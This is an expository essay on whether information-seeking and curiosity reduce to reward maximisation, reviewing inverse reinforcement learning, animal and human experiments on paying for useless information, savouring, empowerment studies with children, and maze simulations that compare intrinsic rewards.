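In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything an agent might do. At the other extreme, a reward of +1 for whatever the agent does and −1 for anything else fits only that behaviour. Many rewards lie in between, because if two rewards both make a policy optimal, so does their sum.

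Animals don't always repeat the same choice, and how often they choose each option tells us a little more. Many models assume a softmax rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably it picks the better option. Working backwards from the observed frequencies gives

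$$Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(a\mid s)+c(s)$$

The number $c(s)$ can take any value, because adding the same amount to every option in a state does not affect the choice between them. A reward that fits the behaviour is then

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

This leaves one free number for each state, like the potentials in reward shaping, which move reward from one moment to another without changing the best policy. Suppose a monkey prefers to learn early whether it will get juice. Its choices in one fixed task can't show whether it likes the moment of learning or the wait that follows. To find out, the experimenter has to change the task, for example by making the wait longer.

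The scale of the reward is also unknown. Someone who chooses the news three times in four values it $\ln 3/\beta\approx1.1/\beta$ more than no news, but we don't know $\beta$. Charging for the news solves this problem. If the same person chooses the news half the time when it costs 2 cents, it is worth 2 cents to them whatever $\beta$ is.

Even a well-designed experiment can't refute the claim that information maximisation reduces to reward maximisation if the reward may depend on the agent's beliefs, because some reward for becoming certain will fit almost any preference for information. Experiments can therefore usefully test the claim only for external rewards.

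### Four questions for an experiment

Suppose that only money counts as reward, and a lottery pays 20 cents or nothing with equal probability. News that can't change the result leaves the expected winnings at 10 cents, so a player who cares only about money should be indifferent to it when it is free and refuse it at any price. This suggests four questions:

- Does the agent still seek information when it cannot change any payoff? If so, an instrumental reduction fails for that choice, unless the agent wrongly believes the information is useful or likes the informative option for another reason, such as a brighter picture.
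- How much external reward will the agent give up for it? The answer puts information and external reward on one scale.
- Does demand grow with the number of bits? An agent that maximises information gain should want two bits more than one.
- Does demand stop when no uncertainty remains? If it doesn't, the agent values something other than information gain.

The delusion box would add another test, of whether an agent also seeks observations that it has written itself.

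### Animals that choose the news

Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka reported in 2009 that monkeys choose to receive advance information about a reward, and that dopamine neurons respond to the prospect of that information. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya, Story and colleagues, 2016) describes a later version of the task. A monkey chose one of three coloured targets by looking at it, then saw a cue and received a large or small amount of water. After one target, the shape of the cue always showed which amount was coming. After another it did so half the time, and after the third it never did.

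The monkeys strongly preferred the target that always revealed the amount of water to the one that revealed it half the time, and preferred that one to the target that never revealed it. If the two amounts were equally likely, the targets provided 1, 0.5 and 0 bits on average, so the monkeys ranked them as an agent maximising information gain would.

Pigeons will give up food to learn sooner whether food is coming. In experiments that Iigaya and colleagues review, pigeons preferred a 20 percent chance of food with immediate news of the outcome to a 50 percent chance without it. In one experiment, some even preferred a 50 percent chance with news to certain food, but only when the wait for the food was long enough.

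An agent that maximised only food would not make these choices if it understood the odds. Undiscounted information gain can't fully explain the choices either, because the number of bits is the same however long the wait.

### People who pay for news they cannot use

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, adapted the animal task for people. Their lottery paid 20 cents or nothing with equal probability. During a wait of about 18 seconds, the participant watched five cards turn over one by one. In one set of cards, mostly black meant a win and mostly red meant a loss, while in the other set the colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted only from a win, so nobody could finish a round with a loss. A price of 5 cents lowered the participant's expected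 winnings from 10 cents to 7.5. The experimenters told participants that their choice of cards had no effect on the result.

In the first experiment, 40 people chose the informative set 44 percent of the time, averaged over the four prices, and gave up 2.9 percent of the available winnings. They chose it much more than half the time when it was free and less often as the price rose. Their preference did not change noticeably over the seven blocks, which counts against the idea that they first mistook the cards for something useful and later realised their mistake.

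The free trials give the cleanest test, because someone who cared only about money would have no reason to prefer either set. At the other prices, Bennett and colleagues tested whether people bought information at a rate above zero. That is weak evidence, since occasional mistakes would produce the same result. Their comparison of two models of choice is more convincing. In one, people value only money. The other adds a penalty for remaining uncertain, which could differ from person to person. The second model fit 37 of the 40 participants better, even after a correction for its extra parameter. It also fit better overall when the researchers left out the free trials.

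A penalty for uncertainty is a belief-dependent reward, but it differs from information gain. Suppose a person loses $k$ for every second spent with one bit of uncertainty. Learning the answer ten seconds earlier is then worth $10k$, although the answer provides one bit whenever it arrives. In a second experiment, Bennett and colleagues had the cards turn over every 1, 3 or 5 seconds. Another 40 people chose the informative set more often when the cards turned faster, although speed mattered much less than price.

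### The news or the anticipation?

Iigaya and colleagues argue that these results can be explained without assigning value to information. People enjoy looking forward to good things, such as a holiday, which economists call savouring. Savouring alone does not make news attractive, because an even chance of a prize would give, on average, half as much pleasure as a certain prize, whether or not people learn the outcome in advance. Iigaya and colleagues therefore propose that a surprise increases the pleasure of the wait that follows.

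For example, suppose that looking forward to a certain prize is worth 1, and that good news adds the amount by which it raised the probability of the prize. If the chance was one half, good news raises the value of the wait to 1.5, while bad news leaves nothing to look forward to. The average is 0.75 with news and 0.5 without, so the news is worth 0.25. For a prize with probability $p$, the news is worth

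$$p\big[1+(1-p)\big]-p=p(1-p)$$

Like entropy, this is zero when the result is certain and highest when $p=0.5$. Demand that rises with uncertainty therefore can't show whether someone wants information or a more enjoyable wait.

The table shows where simple versions of the explanations differ.

| Test | External reward only | Information gain | Penalty for time spent uncertain | Savouring increased by surprise |
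|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free news that cannot change the prize | Indifferent | Wants it | Wants it | Wants it |
| The same news, but a longer wait for the prize | Indifferent | Wants it as much | Wants it more | Wants it more, up to a point |
| An uncertain prize with news, or a certain prize | Certain prize | May choose uncertain | Certain prize | May choose uncertain |
| News about a prize that is no longer available | Indifferent | Wants it | Wants it | No reason to want it |

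The monkeys' choices fit all the explanations except external reward. Bennett's experiments don't exclude savouring, because the informative cards gave winners something to look forward to. Iigaya and colleagues also tested people, and found a stronger preference for advance news when the wait was longer. But without the news, a longer wait also prolongs the uncertainty, so this result does not separate savouring from Bennett's penalty. The pigeons' preference for an uncertain meal over a certain one does separate them, because choosing the certain meal would have removed the uncertainty.

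Some of those pigeons also pecked enthusiastically after good news, but pecked much less while waiting for food that had been certain from the start. Iigaya and colleagues take the pecking as a sign of heightened anticipation. Their model also predicts that the preference will reverse again at very long waits, when the food is too distant to be worth much. Experiments had not yet clearly shown this second reversal.

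A further experiment varied the size of a prize separately from its uncertainty. Each of 257 people received the sum of two random prizes and could look at one of them in advance. They knew the average and range of each prize. Looking at the prize with the wider range removed more uncertainty about the total, whatever the averages were. Yet 127 people favoured both a wider range and a higher average, 45 responded only to the average and 43 only to the range. When the amounts were losses instead of prizes, people tended to look at the one with the smaller expected loss.

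Iigaya's model doesn't predict the preference for higher averages, because the known part of a prize involves no surprise. The researchers explain this preference by proposing that people savour each prize separately and enjoy a prize disproportionately more once they are sure of it. People also differ, so an average over participants can hide several motives.

Savouring would not show that information maximisation reduces to maximising external reward. The pleasure of waiting depends on what the agent expects, so by the usual distinction it is an intrinsic reward. But it is closer to external reward than information gain is, because it gives an agent no reason to learn about anything that doesn't affect a future prize or loss.

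### When the answer is already known

In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, people paid an average of 1.06 cents for information about uncertain outcomes and 0.72 cents for information about certain ones. Monkeys also paid more when the outcome was uncertain. The difference of 0.34 cents is consistent with people valuing a reduction in uncertainty, but they still paid about two thirds as much when there was no uncertainty to reduce, which they would not have done if reducing it were all they wanted.

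Monkeys also look for redundant cues. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, a first cue showed the monkey how likely a reward was. The monkey could then search a display for a second cue that showed whether the reward would come, and it did so even when the first cue had already made this certain.

The monkeys' licking suggests that they understood the task. When the first cue left an even chance of reward, they licked at an intermediate rate if they hadn't found the second cue. Finding it made them lick more if it predicted a reward and less if it predicted none. When the second cue was redundant, it made little difference. They also waited to lick until shortly before the reward was due, which suggests that they did not think finding the cue would produce the reward.

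One possible explanation is conditioned reinforcement, in which a cue becomes attractive because it has often come before a reward. This could explain why a monkey looks at a cue that guarantees juice, but not why it prefers informative cues to ambiguous ones. If a cue's appeal is proportional to the reward it predicts, a cue that guarantees juice has an appeal of 1, a cue that rules it out has 0, and an ambiguous cue has 0.5. The two informative cues also average 0.5, so the monkey should be indifferent.

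### Curiosity with no prize ahead

Information about a missed opportunity is a useful test because it offers no prize to look forward to. *Counterfactual curiosity* describes an experiment by FitzGibbon and others in which 4- and 5-year-olds played a card-matching game on a computer. After each round, they could use "X-ray glasses" to see the card they hadn't chosen. Three quarters of the children looked at least some of the time, and they looked more often after a bad result. Letting them replay the round made no difference, which suggests that they weren't looking only to do better next time.

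Adults will give something up for this kind of information. In another game, participants earned points each time they pumped up a balloon, but lost them if it burst at a random limit. Some were willing to do so afterwards to learn how far they could have gone. The game doesn't entirely rule out a practical motive, since seeing many limits might help someone judge when to stop. Wang and Hayden found that monkeys, too, give up juice to learn what they could have won. Savouring can't readily explain these results, although relief or regret might.

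People sometimes seek answers when there is no prize. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues point out in *Merits of Curiosity* that adults will risk an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) had 55 people play a hiding game without points or payment. Participants chose one of three cartoon characters, watched it disappear behind a hedge and clicked where they thought it would reappear. They could switch characters whenever they liked. One character's hiding places varied widely around a fairly stable centre. Another character stayed close to a centre that often moved. The third was in between on both counts.

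The researchers estimated each person's learning progress as the fall in prediction error from one guess to the next. A rise of one standard deviation in progress reduced the odds of switching by about 12 percent. When people did switch, they favoured characters they had played with less and characters with higher expected progress. An advantage of one standard deviation in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, while the same advantage in expected progress multiplied them by 1.3. Novelty mattered less as the game went on. Players tended to like the intermediate character best and the noisiest one least.

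These results don't fit an agent that seeks only surprise, since the noisiest character would have kept surprising it. But they don't clearly isolate information gain. A lucky guess after a bad one counts as progress even if the player has learned nothing, and a bad miss counts as negative progress. People who enjoyed guessing correctly, and moved on after a miss, might behave much the same way. Their reward would depend on how close the click was to the character, which is a fact about the world rather than about their beliefs.

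Earlier evidence for learning progress in adults was also mixed. Poli and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose among 64 games of varying difficulty. Players' reports of how much they were improving did not predict which game they chose next, although players tended to move from easier games to harder ones and to prefer new games.

### One system for food and facts

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded cells in the lateral habenula, a small region deep in the brain. These cells become less active when a monkey receives more reward than it expected. In the task with the three targets, their response to a cue for a large or small amount of water also depended on whether the monkey had been sure of getting an informative cue. The researchers concluded that the cells signal unexpected information as well as unexpected water, and that animals value information for its own sake.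 Iigaya and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a model in which the animal values savouring instead, so the recordings fit both explanations.

Either way, the shared signals support a reduction by mechanism, because one process appears to assign value to both water and whatever makes information attractive. They do not support an instrumental reduction. If information mattered to the monkeys only as a way to get more water, the cells should not have responded to it in this task, where it couldn't bring any.

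A preference for information may still be useful overall, as Schmidhuber argues in defence of curiosity. Bennett and colleagues suggest that it could help people in natural environments by encouraging them to explore, even though it loses them money in the lottery.

*A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition* (Murayama, 2022) builds a broader theory on the idea of a shared mechanism. A person notices a gap in their knowledge, estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it, and looks for the answer. Finding it feels rewarding, as food does, which makes the person more likely to look for similar information again. As evidence, Murayama cites brain-scanning studies in which solving ambiguous pictures and being curious about trivia activated the brain's reward network. In another study, curiosity about magic tricks and hunger both activated the striatum, part of this network, and the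 shared activity predicted what participants would do to satisfy their curiosity or hunger.

Murayama does not treat knowledge and food as interchangeable. A meal reduces hunger, but learning a fact can reveal new gaps. He illustrates this with a topic of $N$ facts, in which any two facts are related with probability $\alpha$. If a person knows $K$ of them and picked them up at random, the expected number of links between a known and an unknown fact is

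$$\alpha K(N-K)$$

With 30 facts and $\alpha=0.3$, there are 37.5 such gaps when the person knows five facts, 67.5 at 15, and 37.5 at 25. Curiosity can therefore grow during the first half of learning a topic, whereas an ideal Bayesian agent's uncertainty about a fixed world can only fall on average. The ideal agent has every possible question in mind from the start, but people discover new questions as they learn.

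In one experiment that Murayama describes, students read up to ten facts about little-known countries such as Burkina Faso and could stop at any time. When they began with a strong interest in a country, their interest grew as they read, until it levelled off towards the end. If their interest was low at the start, new facts raised it only a little and they stopped early.

The two kinds of reward can also interfere with each other. Under some conditions, when people are paid for an enjoyable task and the payment then stops, their effort falls below its original level, which psychologists call the undermining effect. If the brain simply added the two rewards, effort should return to its original level. In a 2010 study by Murayama and others, a game activated the striatum even in people who had never been paid to play it. This activity was no longer visible in people whom the experimenters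 had paid and then stopped paying.

Murayama's explanation is that money is more noticeable than the pleasure of learning, so it prevents people from generating that pleasure themselves. This keeps a common reward system but drops the assumption that the two rewards simply add together. Most of the brain evidence is correlational. Changing the reward system and measuring the effect on curiosity is a stronger test, and Poli and colleagues cite evidence that dopamine levels influence information seeking. They add that nobody yet knows whether learning progress activates reward circuits in a similar way.

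### Wanting control

Tests of empowerment measure whether people prefer situations in which their actions have varied and predictable effects. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines for making stars, each with three slots. One machine made stars of the same size whichever slot the user chose. Another made small, medium or large stars depending on the slot. The third made all three sizes at random.

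For someone choosing among the slots, the results differ as follows.

| Machine | Variety of results (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same size | 0 | 0 |
| Size depends on the slot | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Size is random | 1.585 | 0 |

When asked which machine they would keep to "work to make new things", 49 percent of the children and 75 percent of the adults chose the one whose slots controlled the size. Fewer chose it for play (31 percent of the children and 59 percent of the adults), and the children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work.

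Yiu and colleagues conclude that people use gains in empowerment as a guide when they learn about causes. Their results show clearly that people can recognise control. When asked for an extra small star, 46 percent of children and 81 percent of adults chose the right machine, compared with 33 percent by chance. But an instrumental account also predicts the preference for control in the work question, since someone who may have to make a particular star needs a machine that can make it reliably. The play question better tests whether people want control for its own sake, and the children showed no clear preference for control when asked it.

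A second study has the same limitation, because it also gave participants a goal, to "make things bigger". One machine's slot controlled the size of a star while its brightness varied at random, and the other's controlled brightness while size varied at random. Given this goal, 73 percent of the 66 children and 80 percent of the 60 adults chose the first machine.

Older experiments with babies come closer to showing control without a goal. Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot, so that kicking made the mobile move. Babies as young as three months learned to kick. In related experiments, babies kept producing an effect after they had stopped watching it, apart from brief glances to check that it still worked. They also smiled when their actions reliably produced the effect, but not when it happened independently of them. The sight of a moving mobile was the same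 in both cases, so a reward for that sight can't explain the difference.

Yiu and colleagues also claim that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment. But a better model can reveal that the agent has less control than it thought, as in the example of the lamp with the cut wire.

### Six intrinsic rewards in one maze

Researchers have explained human exploration in several experiments by different intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress and empowerment. Gruaz and colleagues used simulations to study when such rewards can be distinguished from behaviour. Their agents moved through randomly generated mazes and learned where each action led. Each agent pursued novelty, surprise, information gain, empowerment, maximum occupancy or a reward called SPIE, which favours rarely visited places and the routes to isolated ones.

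They first let an agent wander at random and calculated all six rewards at every step. While the agent was still learning, surprise, information gain and maximum occupancy were almost interchangeable, with correlations of at least 0.87. Novelty and SPIE correlated at about 0.7. Correlations between these two groups were below 0.5, and empowerment correlated negatively with all the others.

The agents' learning rule shows why surprise and information gain are so similar and when they separate. After $C$ tries of an action in a maze with $N$ states, an agent that has reached a certain state $n$ times gives it a probability of

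$$\hat P=\frac{n+1/N}{C+1}$$

The table shows this rule applied to a maze with 100 states. Information gain here is the KL divergence of the new estimate from the old.

| Event | Surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First try of an action | 6.64 | 2.36 |
| 101st try of an action that has always led to the same place | 0.01 | less than 0.001 |
| 101st try of an action that has led to each of two places 50 times | 1.01 | less than 0.001 |

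Both rewards are high for an untried action and low for a familiar, reliable one. They differ only for an action that is familiar but random, so an experiment to distinguish them needs randomness that its participants already understand.

Agents can behave differently despite high correlations. Gruaz and colleagues built mazes of 100 states with four special rooms. The "sink" was easy to enter, the "source" had exits to many parts of the maze, the "stochastic" room moved the agent unpredictably, and the fourth room was neutral. Once the agents knew the maze, they spent their time in different places.

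| Reward | Where the agent went after learning |
|---|---|
| Novelty or SPIE | Almost evenly through the maze |
| Surprise or maximum occupancy | Mainly the stochastic room |
| Information gain | Wherever random movement took it, most often the sink |
| Empowerment | Mainly the source |

The empowerment agent reached the source only when the researchers gave it a correct map. While learning for itself, it stayed in familiar areas, because it expected to have little control over places it did not know.

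The shape of the maze matters as well. In a linear maze where many actions led back to a sink, novelty was among the best rewards for discovering every state. In a branching tree, novelty became one of the worst, because agents seeking it missed parallel branches. An earlier experiment by Xu and others found that novelty was the main drive of human exploration, but it used a maze much like the linear one. Gruaz and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the experiment in a branching maze.

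They also measured how well each intrinsic reward helped an agent find an external reward. Information gain did best when the external reward was present from the start, or when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned where it was. Novelty did best when the external reward appeared late and without notice. A mixture of the two did nearly as well as the best single intrinsic reward in all three situations. An animal that evolved to find food might therefore seek novelty, information or both, depending on how food appeared in its environment.

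An observer also has to watch the agent while it still has something to learn. The information-seeking agent moved at random at the end because it had nothing left to learn, so every action had the same value. An agent with a constant reward would move at random from the start, so the two can't be told apart by their behaviour at the end.
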